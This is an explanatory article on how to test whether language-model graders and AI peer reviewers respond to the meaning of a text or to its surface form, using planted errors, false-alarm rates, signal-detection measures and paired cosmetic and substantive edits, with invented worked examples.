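# Do language-model graders detect planted defects, or respond to surface form?

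## What would it mean for a language-model grader to read a document?

A language-model grader is a large language model asked to score, compare or criticise a text, such as a chatbot's answer, a school essay or a research paper. Researchers mostly call the practice "LLM-as-a-judge", and it is attractive mainly because human marking is slow and costly. A grader returns a verdict quickly, often with an explanation that sounds like somebody who followed the argument. Language models can easily write such explanations whatever the mark is based on, so an explanation doesn't show whether the grader read the text. Reading here means that the mark depends on what the text says, rather than on features that good texts tend to have, such as length, tidy structure and a confident academic tone.

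The answer matters because language models already help to judge AI systems, scientific papers and pupils' writing. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) notes that AI developers use graders to evaluate models and to generate feedback for training them. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, describe how AAAI-26, a large AI conference, attached one machine-written review to each of 22,977 submitted papers. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, surveyed reviewers at another conference, ICML 2026, and found that 22.5% of those working under a complete ban on language models had used one anyway, though not necessarily to judge the paper. No More Marking, an assessment company, reports in *Solving marking at scale!* (2026) that its blend of human and AI judgement has assessed nearly half a million pieces of pupils' writing.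 Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026), in *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, tried automated scoring on trial data from national exams. England's exams regulator, Ofqual, is more cautious and does not allow AI to be the sole marker of a regulated qualification.

### What goes in and what comes out

A grader can use only its prompt, what the model learned in training, and any tools it can call. The prompt contains instructions, the text to grade, usually the question or assignment, and sometimes a rubric (a list of criteria with the marks each one earns). *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes three ways to set up such a prompt, and a current textbook, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), still teaches the same three.

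In one design, the grader sees a single text and returns a score. Zheng and colleagues ask for a short explanation and then a rating from 1 to 10, and tell the model to weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. Other versions omit the explanation. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), for example, asks for only an integer from 0 to 100. Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, write single-text grading as f(P, I, A) → (explanation, score), where P is the grading prompt, I the instruction and A the text written in response. None of these inputs specifies what a correct text would contain, so the grader has to find errors by checking the text against itself or against its own knowledge.

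In a pairwise comparison, the grader sees two responses to the same instruction and returns a preference or a tie. Small differences show up better this way, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of texts, so 100 essays make 4,950 pairs. The order of the responses can also change the verdict. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the positions of two very similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in only 65% of cases. Testers therefore usually run each pair in both orders and count a win only if the same response wins in both.

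In **reference-guided grading**, the prompt also contains a correct answer. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 ten mathematics questions with pairs of answers, in both orders, and it passed a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. With a reference solution in the prompt, it did so in 3 of 20. Twenty trials is a tiny sample, but *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) also found that a reference helped, raising the average accuracy of eleven open models, measured against human preferences, from 67.8% to 73.6%.

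In the mathematics result, GPT-4 itself had written the reference answer before seeing the answers it was to grade. In one published example, a man buys books for $100, $90 and $90. When asked directly, GPT-4 gave the correct total, $280. When asked to compare two wrong answers, $115 and $295, it set up the correct sum but gave the total as 295 and declared that answer accurate. GPT-4 could do the arithmetic but didn't apply it to the text it was grading, and this kind of failure is easy to miss if we test only what a model knows.

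Giving a grader a reference answer also changes what a test can establish, because the grader can succeed by spotting a mismatch between two texts. That is a narrower skill than noticing that a single text is wrong. The difference hardly matters for exam questions, which have mark schemes, but a new research paper has no correct version to compare it with.

An AI reviewer, a grader that writes reviews of research papers, may not give a number. The AAAI-26 system took in each paper as a PDF and as converted text, then examined it in five stages (story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance), running code and searching the web as it did so. It then criticised and revised its own draft. The final review contained a synopsis and lists of strengths and weaknesses, but Biswas and colleagues deliberately left out any score or recommendation. For this kind of output, a change in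 the grader's response means a change in what the review reports.

### Two hypotheses about the same grader

To test whether the mark depends on the meaning, a tester has to change the meaning and the wording separately. Take this invented passage from a report on a drug trial:

> Sixty patients took the drug and sixty took a placebo. Pain scores fell by 30% in the drug group and by 10% in the placebo group. The drug therefore relieved pain better than the placebo.

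If we swap the two percentages in the second sentence, the placebo group improves more, which contradicts the conclusion. This swap is a **substantive edit**, a change that makes a text false, unsupported, contradictory or incomplete. Deleting the placebo group's result would also be a substantive edit, because it would leave the comparison unsupported. A **planted error** is a defect that someone deliberately puts into a document, knowing what it is and where it is.

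A **cosmetic edit** changes wording, spelling, layout or style and leaves the content as it was:

> Sixty patients got the drug, sixty got placebo. Pain scores droped 30% with the drug, and with placebo they droped 10%. So for pain the drug beat placebo.

This version is clumsier but reports the same trial with the same result. The substantive edit introduced no new word or number, so a measure based on how different the page looks would wrongly rank it as less important than the cosmetic edit, which altered every sentence.

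Whether a grader should ignore a cosmetic edit depends on what the mark is for. Doddapaneni and colleagues treat spelling and grammar mistakes in long-form answers as defects that should lower the mark, and in a language exam they clearly should. The hypotheses below concern marks for content.

A grader gives document d an average score of s(d) over several runs. A substantive edit turns d into d_sub, and a cosmetic edit turns it into d_cos.

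- If the grader reads, s(d_sub) is clearly lower than s(d), and s(d_cos) is about equal to s(d).
- If the grader matches surface form, s(d_sub) is about equal to s(d), and s(d_cos) moves, down when the edit roughens the prose and up when it polishes it.

The same predictions apply to the other kinds of output. When comparing two versions, a grader that reads prefers the original to the damaged version, whichever comes first, and calls a tie between the original and its paraphrase. In a written review, it points out the contradiction in the damaged passage and does not object to the content of the clumsy one.

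Marks are averaged over runs because a generative model may give the same script different marks on different occasions, as Williamson points out in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for Ofqual. A tester can't learn anything from a half-point drop if the mark varies by a point even when the script hasn't changed.

"Reading" in this sense describes only behaviour, so a grader counts as reading if its marks follow the content through every such edit. Williamson also holds that current language models lack true semantic understanding. That may be right, but the hypotheses do not depend on it.

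Both halves of each prediction are needed. A grader that gives every essay 7 out of 10 is unaffected by cosmetic edits, but it is also unaffected by defects. Doddapaneni and colleagues found the opposite failure when they tested Llama-3-70B-Instruct with a reference answer. It gave full marks to at most 5% of the damaged answers in any category, but also to only 13% of the answers with harmless changes, mostly paraphrases. Much of its apparent skill at detecting errors was therefore just harsh grading. A tester who only planted errors would have called it the best grader in the study.

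Most graders probably fall somewhere between the two hypotheses, and the same grader can fall at different points for different kinds of error. In the same experiments, when GPT-4-Turbo scored answers one at a time with an explanation, it left its score unchanged for 25% of the answers with planted reasoning errors and 54% of those with planted factual errors. These figures are more useful separately than averaged, because someone using the model to check calculations needs the first and someone checking biographies needs the second.

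### Why agreement with human marks cannot decide

The usual way to validate a grader is to compare its marks with human ones, and graders often do well. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of the comparisons in which both stated a consistent preference, while humans agreed with each other on 81%. When ties and verdicts that changed with the order of the answers were included, the figures were 66% and 63%. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), 36 of 54 models reached a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores. Live exams use the same comparison. New Jersey's education department says that regular checks make sure the scores from its automated essay engine match human scores, according to the trade outlet GovTech.

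Good content and good presentation usually occur together. Students who understand the material tend to write clearer paragraphs about it, and careful researchers tend to format their tables. A grader that judged only presentation would therefore still rank most work in roughly the right order.

In an invented example, experts give six essays marks out of 10 for content alone. Grader R also marks content but is always one point off. Grader S responds only to fluency and layout.

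| Text | Experts | Grader R | Grader S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay A | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Essay B | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Essay C | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Essay D | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Essay E | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Essay F | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| Essay F after a substantive edit | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| Essay F after a cosmetic edit | 9 | 8 | 4 |

On the six original essays, both graders correlate with the experts at 0.89, which would be a good result in most validation studies. The graders gave identical scores to all six, so no other statistic computed from those scores could tell them apart. Their scores differ only in the last two rows, which are for edited versions of the essay.

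Real graders are unlikely to coincide so exactly, but data from Zheng and colleagues may show the same mechanism. Agreement between GPT-4 and humans rose from 70% for closely matched chatbots to nearly 100% for badly mismatched ones. A much stronger chatbot probably writes answers that are both more correct and better presented, so either quality would lead a grader to the right choice. Easy pairs like these can account for much of a high average agreement rate.

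Williamson argues that if agreement is the only evidence, a validation study can claim at most that the system predicts human marks, not that it marks as a human does. Without further investigation, for example, nobody could tell whether an AI marker had based its score on the first half of a student's answer and ignored the rest. The difference matters in practice once candidates know what is marking them. Williamson reviews earlier research predicting that students will put their effort into whatever the system can detect. When they do, presentation stops tracking content, and Grader S loses its correlation.

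Agreement with competent markers is still useful. A grader that disagrees badly with them has a problem, and agreement on fluent but wrong essays would be evidence that the grader reads them. But someone would have to find enough of those essays and establish that they were wrong. It is easier to edit known errors into fluent essays, which also keeps the rest of the text fixed.

Agreement figures can also mislead for reasons unrelated to presentation. *EuroExec* (2026), a study of executive decision tasks, found that a model judge's scores correlated better with human evaluators' scores than those evaluators' scores did with one another. The judge had overrated the best systems and underrated the worst, and this wider spread had strengthened the correlation. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three models and three people rated analyses of human-rights cases. On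 comprehensiveness, the models agreed with each other far more than the people did (0.41 against 0.09, where 1 is perfect agreement), yet each model correlated only weakly with the human average, at 0.16 to 0.33. The weak correlations may not be entirely the models' fault, since people who agree so little provide an unreliable standard.

Human markers may also be swayed by polish. If they are, a grader with the same weakness would agree with them more closely because of it. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues more generally that high agreement with human judgements means nothing if those judgements are unsound, and that validation has to separate shared assessment from shared error. A planted error avoids this problem if the edit really damaged the text, because the tester then knows that the document got worse without asking a marker.

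## How do you build and score a test with planted errors?

Software engineers have used this kind of test for decades. In error seeding, they put known bugs into a program and count how many a tester finds. In mutation testing, they make small changes to the code and check whether its automatic tests start to fail. A test of a grader plants errors in a document instead, and its main result is the **detection rate**, the share of planted errors that the grader reports. This rate can be misleading, since it may be low because the errors were impossible to find or high because the grader flags nearly everything.

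### Choosing documents and writing the errors

The source documents should be sound before errors are planted, because an existing mistake can distort the scores. A grader that reports the existing mistake but misses the planted one gets no credit for the correct finding. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) therefore used papers that had passed peer review at a machine-learning conference, which makes existing mistakes less likely but doesn't rule them out.

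The documents should also be new to the model. A model that saw the original in training may notice that a sentence has changed without understanding it. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, therefore used papers that appeared after the knowledge cut-off of every model they tested. Even so, a model may have seen the papers. Xi and colleagues point out that cut-off dates usually describe the main training run, and that developers don't guarantee that later tuning used nothing more recent.

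Next the tester decides what kinds of defect to plant. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) started from a list of 62 error categories for psychology papers, which drew on existing checklists. With a list like this, the tester can calculate a separate detection rate for each type of error. Xi and colleagues object that a fixed list covers only some of the mistakes a paper could contain, and may have little to do with the paper's argument. They had a language model extract each paper's main claims and then write errors that undermine them.

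The tester also chooses how hard the errors are to find. Litvak discarded a first set of errors because the models found them too easily. Zubeldia and colleagues planted errors at three levels of difficulty, ranging from a ratio of 0.34 that became 0.35 in the abstract to a sample of 14 galaxies that became 140. Xi and colleagues had a model write errors and discarded any that the same model could then find. A detection rate therefore depends on both the grader and the set of errors, so 40% on one set may be a better result than 70% on another.

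Here is an invented passage to work with:

> We randomly assigned 80 adults with insomnia to a six-week sleep course (40 people) or a waiting list (40 people), and followed them until the course ended. Everyone avoided caffeine after noon. The average time to fall asleep fell from 50 to 30 minutes in the course group and from 50 to 45 minutes on the waiting list, so the course group improved by 15 minutes more. The course therefore helped people fall asleep faster over the six weeks.

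A tester could plant four errors in it:

- an arithmetic error, by changing "15 minutes more" to "25 minutes more";
- an unsupported claim, by changing "over the six weeks" to "for at least a year";
- a false fact, by changing "a stimulant" to "a sedative";
- an omission, a defect made by deleting needed information, by removing "at random".

### What the error contradicts

A reader can find the arithmetic error by subtracting two numbers in the same sentence. The course group improved by 20 minutes and the waiting-list group by 5, so the difference is 15. The unsupported claim conflicts with the first sentence, which says that the researchers stopped following people when the course ended. Both errors are good tests of reading because a grader has to connect two parts of the text to find them.

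The caffeine error is different because nothing else in the passage explains what caffeine does. An error like this mainly tests recall. A grader could catch it from that one sentence while ignoring the rest of the study, and a grader that missed it might have followed every step but not known the fact. The omission contradicts nothing, so a reader notices it only by knowing what a trial report should contain.

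These categories can change what a result means. Some of the planted errors in the test by Zubeldia and colleagues misreport a cited paper. One gives a percentage from earlier work as 16.5 instead of 14.3, and a grader can find it only by opening the cited paper or remembering it. Other errors can be found with general knowledge of the field, such as a well-known method credited to the wrong source. With the same long prompt, GPT-5.5 found 18% of the citation errors in astrophysics papers and 58% of those in machine-learning papers. Part of the reason is probably that general knowledge was enough for 14 of the 45 machine-learning errors but only 4 of the 45 in astrophysics. The models also seemed to know the machine-learning literature better. The two percentages alone therefore don't show that GPT-5.5 reads machine-learning papers more carefully.

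A tester can also hide a planted error by changing other numbers to match it. Suppose we change the difference to 25 minutes and also change the course group's final time from 30 minutes to 20. The course group now improves by 30 minutes and the waiting list by 5, so 25 is correct. The passage reports a result that never happened, but it is consistent, so a grader that raises no objection has made no mistake. Similarly, a mathematical derivation can be valid at every step but start from a wrong equation. Checking the steps won't reveal the error, though knowing the right equation might.

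Whoever writes the edits must therefore decide how much of the surrounding text to change. Each extra change makes the error less conspicuous but may also remove evidence against it. Xi and colleagues let the model alter several passages to plant one error, so that the paper stayed coherent, but told it to keep the error detectable from the text. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, deliberately left the contradicting text in place. In one example, a speed-up of 2.25 times becomes 2.5 times, while the results section still reports 2.25.

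### Checking that the errors can be found

A **detectability check** establishes that a careful reader could find the planted error from the material the grader receives. The most explicit version comes from Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*. They gave a second language model the original wording, the edited wording, the surrounding text and up to five related snippets from elsewhere in the paper. It then answered four yes-or-no questions, which in simplified form are:

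1. Is the edited text well formed when read on its own?
2. Is there concrete evidence to judge it against?
3. Does the edit contradict that evidence?
4. Does the edit look like a typo, or change only the appearance of the text?

An edit was kept only if the answers to the first three questions were yes and the answer to the fourth was no. The evidence of an error usually had to come from the paper, although some errors of method, such as treating a p-value of 0.20 as strong evidence, are visible in the edited sentence.

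The arithmetic error and the unsupported claim in the sleep study would pass. The caffeine error would fail the second question, since the passage contains no evidence about caffeine. A tester who wants to keep it should score it separately, as a test of recall. The omission would probably fail too, and the tester should check separately whether a competent reader would expect the missing information and whether it appears elsewhere in the document.

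A language model performs this check and may pass errors that a specialist would reject, so people should inspect a sample. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, one author examined 40 of the surviving edits and judged 33 to be valid errors.

A planted error can be a fair test of one grader but not of another, depending on what each receives. Alharbi kept a separate group of nine errors that only a figure contradicts, which a text-only grader cannot check. One public tool in the test by Zubeldia and colleagues accepts only the first 15 pages of a paper, and the longest paper had 19. An error on page 17 would count as a miss even though the tool never received that page.

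### Running the grader and matching its comments

The grader reads the damaged copy and the clean copy in separate sessions, with identical instructions. The clean copy is the control, because it shows how often the grader reports a problem when the tester has changed nothing. A damaged copy can hold one planted error or many, but errors close together may affect each other's chances of being detected. For a passage as short as the sleep study, four copies with one error each would be safer.

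Since a grader's output varies from run to run, Alharbi generated every review three times. The tester should decide in advance how to combine the runs. If a grader has a 40% chance of reporting an error on each run, and the runs are independent, counting the error as found when any of three runs reports it raises the detection rate to 78%. Real runs may be much less independent. When Litvak ran each general-purpose model three times, the repeats found no additional errors, though he didn't try settings that make the output more random.

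Someone then has to decide whether a comment refers to the planted error. This **matching judge** can be a person or another language model. For a test of reading, the comment should identify both where the error is and what is wrong, which is the rule Alharbi used, with quoted evidence as a further requirement. For the sleep study, the rule works out like this:

| Planted error | Counts as a detection | Does not count |
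|---|---|---|
| "25 minutes more" | The difference between the groups should be 15 minutes. | The paper should report the spread of the sleep times. |
| "for at least a year" | The study stopped at six weeks, so it can't support a claim about a year. | A longer follow-up would be useful. |
| "a sedative" | Caffeine is a stimulant. | The study should have measured caffeine intake. |
| "at random" deleted | The paper doesn't say how it assigned people to the groups. | The sample is small. |

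The comments in the last column are reasonable, but they apply just as well to the clean copy. Checking for this helps settle doubtful cases. For example, "A longer follow-up would be useful" may sound close to the planted error, but a grader could write it about almost any short trial without noticing the claim about a year.

Published rules for counting a detection vary in strictness. Nguyen and colleagues first required an overlap of at least 75% between the edited text and the passage that the comment quotes. A language model then rated from 1 to 5 how well the explanation identified the planted error, and a rating of 3 or more counted as a detection. In a trial with 58 planted errors, moving the overlap threshold anywhere between 60% and 90% changed the number of detections by at most one.

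Xi and colleagues needed only the location. They asked each model for suspicious excerpts and compared these with the passages affected by the error, using

similarity = 1 − (word edits needed to turn one excerpt into the other) / (words in the longer excerpt).

Suppose the planted text is "so the course group improved by 25 minutes more" and the grader returns "the course group improved by 25 minutes". Two of the nine words are missing, so the similarity is 1 − 2/9, or 0.78, which is above the paper's threshold of 0.5. A language model could also approve a match below the threshold. This scoring suits the paper's purpose of directing a human reviewer to doubtful passages. A match is weaker evidence that the grader understood the text, because a grader can pick out the right sentence for a bad reason.

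*ProReviewer* (2026) counts an error as detected only if the review mentions it among the weaknesses. A tester also has to choose whether to score the final review or the system's working log. *ProReviewer* reports that its system sometimes identified an error in the log but left it out of the review, so scoring the log gives a higher detection rate. Only the rate from the review describes what an author or editor would see.

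Matching is fairly reliable when the judge has a list of the planted errors. Zubeldia and colleagues used a majority vote of three models from different companies, and on one paper a human annotator agreed with 127 of the 132 verdicts. In the other five, the models counted an error as detected and the annotator did not, which raised the paper's detection rate from 31.1% to 34.8%.

### Why the detection rate needs a false-alarm rate

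A **false alarm** is a report of a defect that isn't there. Suppose two graders each read 100 defective passages and 100 clean ones. Grader A flags 60 of the defective passages and 30 of the clean ones. Grader B flags 40 and 5. Grader A has the better detection rate, but a third of its flags are false alarms, compared with a ninth of Grader B's, so its flags are weaker evidence of a defect. A grader that flagged 60% of all passages at random would, on average, have the same detection rate as Grader A.

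Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, separates two things that a detection rate mixes together. One is sensitivity, how well the grader tells defective passages from clean ones. The other is the criterion, how much evidence it needs before it complains. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, applies the theory to language models, and *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

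d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the proportion of defective passages that the grader flags, and F is the proportion of clean passages it flags. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0, and z is positive for higher proportions and negative for lower ones. Sensitivity, d′ (pronounced "d prime"), is 0 for a grader that flags clean and defective passages equally often. A positive criterion c means the grader is biased toward not flagging passages.

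| | Defective passages flagged | Clean passages flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.253 − (−0.524) = 0.78 | 0.14 |
| Grader B | 40 of 100 | 5 of 100 | −0.253 − (−1.645) = 1.39 | 0.95 |

Grader B is better than grader A at telling defective passages from clean ones, and it finds fewer errors only because it is more cautious. If it flagged 30 clean passages in 100, as grader A does, and its d′ stayed the same, it would find about 81 in 100 defective ones. If grader A flagged only 5 clean passages in 100, it would find about 19 in 100 defective ones. These projections assume that the evidence for clean and defective passages follows two normal curves with equal spread, and that changing the criterion does not change sensitivity. The second assumption can fail for language models. When Cacioli changed the temperature, which controls how random a model's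 output is, both sensitivity and criterion changed.

The difference between the graders is bigger in ordinary use, where most passages are clean. In a document with 100 passages, 4 of them defective, grader A would on average flag 2.4 defective passages and 28.8 clean ones, so about one flag in thirteen would be right. Grader B would flag 1.6 defective passages and 4.8 clean ones, so one flag in four would be right.

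If a grader flags no clean passages, z(F) is minus infinity and d′ has no finite value. The usual remedy is the log-linear correction, which adds 0.5 to each count of flagged passages and 1 to each total, so zero false alarms in 100 becomes 0.5 in 101. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses this correction.

Published figures are often not enough for this calculation. Litvak did not measure false alarms, and neither did Nguyen and colleagues in their benchmark. Zubeldia and colleagues did, but their false-positive rate is the share of a grader's comments on clean papers that are false, which is different from F. If a grader makes 10 comments on 1,000 clean passages and 5 are false, its false-positive rate by their definition is 50%, while F is 0.5%.

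Their figures still give some indication of whether a higher detection rate comes from a looser criterion. When they replaced a one-sentence request for a review with a 471-word prompt naming the kinds of error to look for, GPT-5.5's detection rate on astrophysics papers rose from 60.5% to 68.9%. The share of its comments on clean copies that were false also rose, from 8.7% to 17.1%. As a rule of thumb, *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (2026) treats hits and false alarms that rise together as a sign of greater readiness to respond, and falling hits with rising false alarms as a sign of lost sensitivity. The longer prompt may therefore have made GPT-5.5 readier to flag errors, but without F we can't tell whether it also became better at spotting them.

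F is hard to measure because a complaint about the clean copy may be correct. The original paper can have faults that nobody planted, and no answer key lists them. In the study by Zubeldia and colleagues, the judges' verdicts correlated at 0.90 or above when they matched comments to planted errors, but at 0.32 to 0.58 when they decided whether general complaints about clean copies were justified. False-alarm rates are therefore usually less certain than detection rates, even when both come from the same experiment.

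### How many comments may the grader make?

A longer list of complaints has more chances to include the planted error. Xi and colleagues asked for up to ten excerpts per paper, with the most serious first. GPT-5's first choice contained the error in 9.0% of papers. The rate rose to 19.2% counting its top three choices, 30.0% counting the top six and 39.1% counting all ten. The model and the papers were the same throughout, so the rate more than quadrupled only because the scorer counted more excerpts. Xi and colleagues limited the number and length of excerpts because a model could otherwise return the whole paper and score 100%.

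Most AI reviewers set their own output length. Litvak lists the total number of comments next to the number of errors caught, and the systems that made more comments usually caught more errors. Across ten papers with 100 planted errors, one version of GPT-5.5 made 704 comments and caught 66 errors, while Reviewer3, a commercial tool, made 125 and caught 30. But GPT-5.5 with more reasoning caught 71 with only 512 comments, so volume doesn't explain all of the difference. A test that doesn't measure false alarms should at least report the number of comments alongside the detection rate. Giving all graders the same limit on comments would be better.

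### Putting an interval on the rate

Nguyen and colleagues explain that errors in the same document share a subject and a style of writing, so a grader that catches one is more likely to catch the others. Treating these errors as independent tests makes the result look more precise than it is.

Suppose a tester plants ten errors in each of ten documents, and the grader finds 10, 9, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 3, 2 and 1 of them. The detection rate is 60%. The ordinary formula for 100 independent trials gives a 95% interval from about 50% to 70%. A **cluster bootstrap** takes the grouping into account:

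1. Draw ten documents at random from the ten, with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Add up the detected errors in that draw and divide by the planted ones.
3. Repeat this several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results.

For these counts, the interval runs from about 41% to 78%, nearly twice as wide. Most of the uncertainty comes from differences between documents, so planting more errors in the same ten would barely narrow the interval, while adding documents would narrow it much more.

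Reviewing the same error repeatedly causes the same problem, because three reviews of one error still test only one error. Alharbi had many reviews of each of 145 errors, and his statistical model treated all the verdicts on one error as a single cluster.

Zubeldia and colleagues compared two graders that read the same papers by repeatedly resampling the papers, each time recalculating both graders' rates and the difference between them. A paper that is hard for both graders then lowers both rates and has little effect on the difference.

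## How do you separate sensitivity to meaning from sensitivity to wording?

Many graders return only a score, with no comments that a matching judge could check. A drop in the score is hard to interpret because planting an error also changes some of the wording, and the grader may have reacted to either.

### Four versions of one sentence

The tester makes two choices, whether to change the meaning and whether to change the wording. Together they give four versions of a sentence:

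| | Same meaning | Changed meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same wording | The drug reduced mortality from 12% to 8%. | The drug reduced mortality from 8% to 12%. |
| New wording | Deaths fell from 12 in every 100 patients to 8 with the drug. | Deaths fell from 8 in every 100 patients to 12 with the drug. |

The top-left sentence is the original. Submitting it twice shows how much the score varies when nothing has changed. The top-right version uses the same words and numbers but contradicts itself, since 12% is more than 8%. This is a **surface-preserving edit**, a substantive edit that keeps the sentence's length, syntax, vocabulary and tone almost unchanged. The bottom-left version is a faithful paraphrase, and the bottom-right version is that paraphrase with the error added.

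Comparing the columns gives the effect of meaning, and comparing the rows gives the effect of wording. The bottom-right version can matter because the error's effect may depend on the wording. If the error lowers the score by three points in the original wording but not at all in the paraphrase, the grader can detect the error only in some phrasings. A test with only the other three versions would miss this.

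*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) shows that a model can do very badly on such a grid despite good ordinary accuracy. It tested two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, fine-tuned to decide whether two questions ask the same thing. Both were about 91% accurate on ordinary pairs. "Does Anna love Benjamin?" and "Is Benjamin loved by Anna?" ask the same thing in different words, and RoBERTa got 98.6% of such pairs wrong. "Does Danielle support Alyssa?" and "Is Danielle supported by Alyssa?" look more alike but ask different things, and RoBERTa got all of those wrong. BERT's error rates were 65.8% and 97.4%. A bias toward calling questions the same could explain RoBERTa's errors on the second test, but not on the first, where "same" was the correct answer.

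### Where the design comes from

Researchers first used paired edits to test classifiers, models that sort texts into categories. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to reverse the verdict of film reviews without making unnecessary changes. One edit changed the "worst" scene to the "wildest" and 3 stars to 8. An older type of neural network, trained on unedited reviews, correctly classified 79.3% of the originals but only 55.7% of the edited versions, close to the 50% expected from guessing. It had partly learned to rely on words that merely tend to appear in good or bad reviews, such as genre names. BERT lost less accuracy on the edited reviews, but it lost more than 30 points on a second task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, when the sentence pairs were edited.

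Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, made similar edits by hand to test items from ten existing datasets. A contrast set is a group of near-identical items, most of which have a different right answer from the original. The edits keep any superficial clue a model might be exploiting, so the clue now points to the wrong answer. Model performance on the contrast sets fell by up to 25%. They also point out that such a test can expose a failure but can't confirm success, because nobody can write every possible edit. The same limit applies to tests of graders.

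Ribeiro and colleagues combined invariance tests and directional tests in one tool, CheckList. They borrowed the idea from metamorphic testing in software engineering, which checks how two outputs are related instead of checking each against a right answer. An invariance test changes the input in a way that shouldn't affect the output, while a directional test changes it in a way that should move the output in a known direction. For a grader, invariance tests use cosmetic edits and directional tests use substantive ones.

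Sai, Dixit and colleagues (2021), in *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics*, then applied the method to scoring. They tested 25 automatic metrics for machine-written text, such as translations and summaries, using 34 kinds of edit. Some edits damaged the content, for example by naming Kate instead of Cameron as the director of *Titanic*. Others were harmless, such as changing "2 hours" to "two hours". People also scored the edited texts, which gave an expected size and direction for each change in score. The metrics often disagreed with these human scores.

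Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021), in *UnNatural Language Inference*, shuffled the words in pairs of sentences and asked models whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. For 98.7% of the pairs in one dataset, at least one of 100 shuffles still received the label that was right for the original pair. A model guessing among three labels would almost certainly be right at least once in 100 tries, so this figure is weaker evidence that models ignore word order than it seems.

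A model that treats shuffled sentences as meaningless should answer "neither" every time, and a model that has difficulty interpreting them should spread its answers evenly. A model that ignores word order should answer as if the sentences had not been shuffled. Of these three predictions, which were made beforehand, the real models came closest to the third.

*BERT & Family Eat Word Salad* (2021) found a similar tendency with nine kinds of destructive edit, but simple changes to training taught models to reject such input. *Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation* (2023) had similar success by adding shuffled examples, labelled invalid, to the training data. So the insensitivity wasn't a fixed limit of these models, though learning to reject shuffled text is much easier than learning to check an argument.

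All of these classifiers and metrics are far weaker than current graders, so their failure rates are weak evidence of what a grader misses today. Researchers still use the method, though. Doddapaneni and colleagues drew on CheckList and its successors to test language-model graders, and *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (Dycke and Gurevych, 2025) extended paired edits to whole papers.

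In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) released a tool that generates both kinds of edit for any grader. Their trial used only 10 to 16 items per test, so one item could move a result by 6 to 10 percentage points. For school essays, they left out the edits that reverse the meaning. They instead had a model write essays to match each mark on the scale and checked whether graders gave the intended mark. These essays probably differ in both content and polish, so the test can't separate their effects on the grade.

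### A catalogue of surface-preserving edits

These invented examples use single sentences, but in a real test each would sit inside a longer document:

| Edit | Original | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | The drug was safe for children. | The drug was not safe for children. |
| Swapped roles | The drug outperformed the placebo. | The placebo outperformed the drug. |
| Reversed cause and effect | Poor sleep caused the headaches. | The headaches caused poor sleep. |
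| Altered number or unit | Patients took 50 milligrams a day. | Patients took 50 grams a day. |
| Dropped condition | The drug lowered blood pressure in patients over 60. | The drug lowered blood pressure in patients. |
| Changed quantifier | Some patients recovered within a week. | All patients recovered within a week. |
| Nonsense content | Because the drug reduced swelling, patients walked further. | Because the lamp forgave gravel, ladders sang further. |

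Swapping roles or reversing cause and effect keeps the same words, so a grader that registered only which words occur couldn't react to the change. A lower score is therefore good evidence that the grader takes account of who did what. It is weaker evidence that the grader compared the sentence with the rest of the document, because few trial reports conclude that a placebo outperformed a drug, and a grader could mark that sentence down for being odd. Reversed causes often sound natural. Headaches do cause poor sleep, so a sentence edited to say that is wrong only if the study supports the opposite direction.

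Changing a negation or quantifier tests whether a grader detects a one-word change in meaning, but it can also make the result sound better or worse. A grader might lower the score for "not safe" because the result is disappointing, without detecting that it contradicts the data. It might even raise the score for "all patients recovered" because a bold claim looks like a stronger finding. The tester can check for this by also planting errors that make the result sound better, such as changing "not safe" to "safe" in a study that found harm. A grader that responds to meaning should lower the score whether the error makes the result sound better or worse.

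Numbers and units are easy to edit in bulk without changing the length of a sentence. A tiny change, such as 12% to 13%, may be too small an error to affect a reasonable mark. But a grader can catch a huge change without following the study. For example, 50 grams is an absurd dose for almost any drug. It is most useful to change a number that the text repeats or implies elsewhere.

Deleting a condition from a claim, such as an age limit, tests whether the grader detects that the claim is now broader than its evidence. The edited sentence looks fine by itself, so the grader has to find the limit elsewhere in the document, perhaps in a description of who took part. If the document mentioned the limit only once, the edit also removes the evidence of the error.

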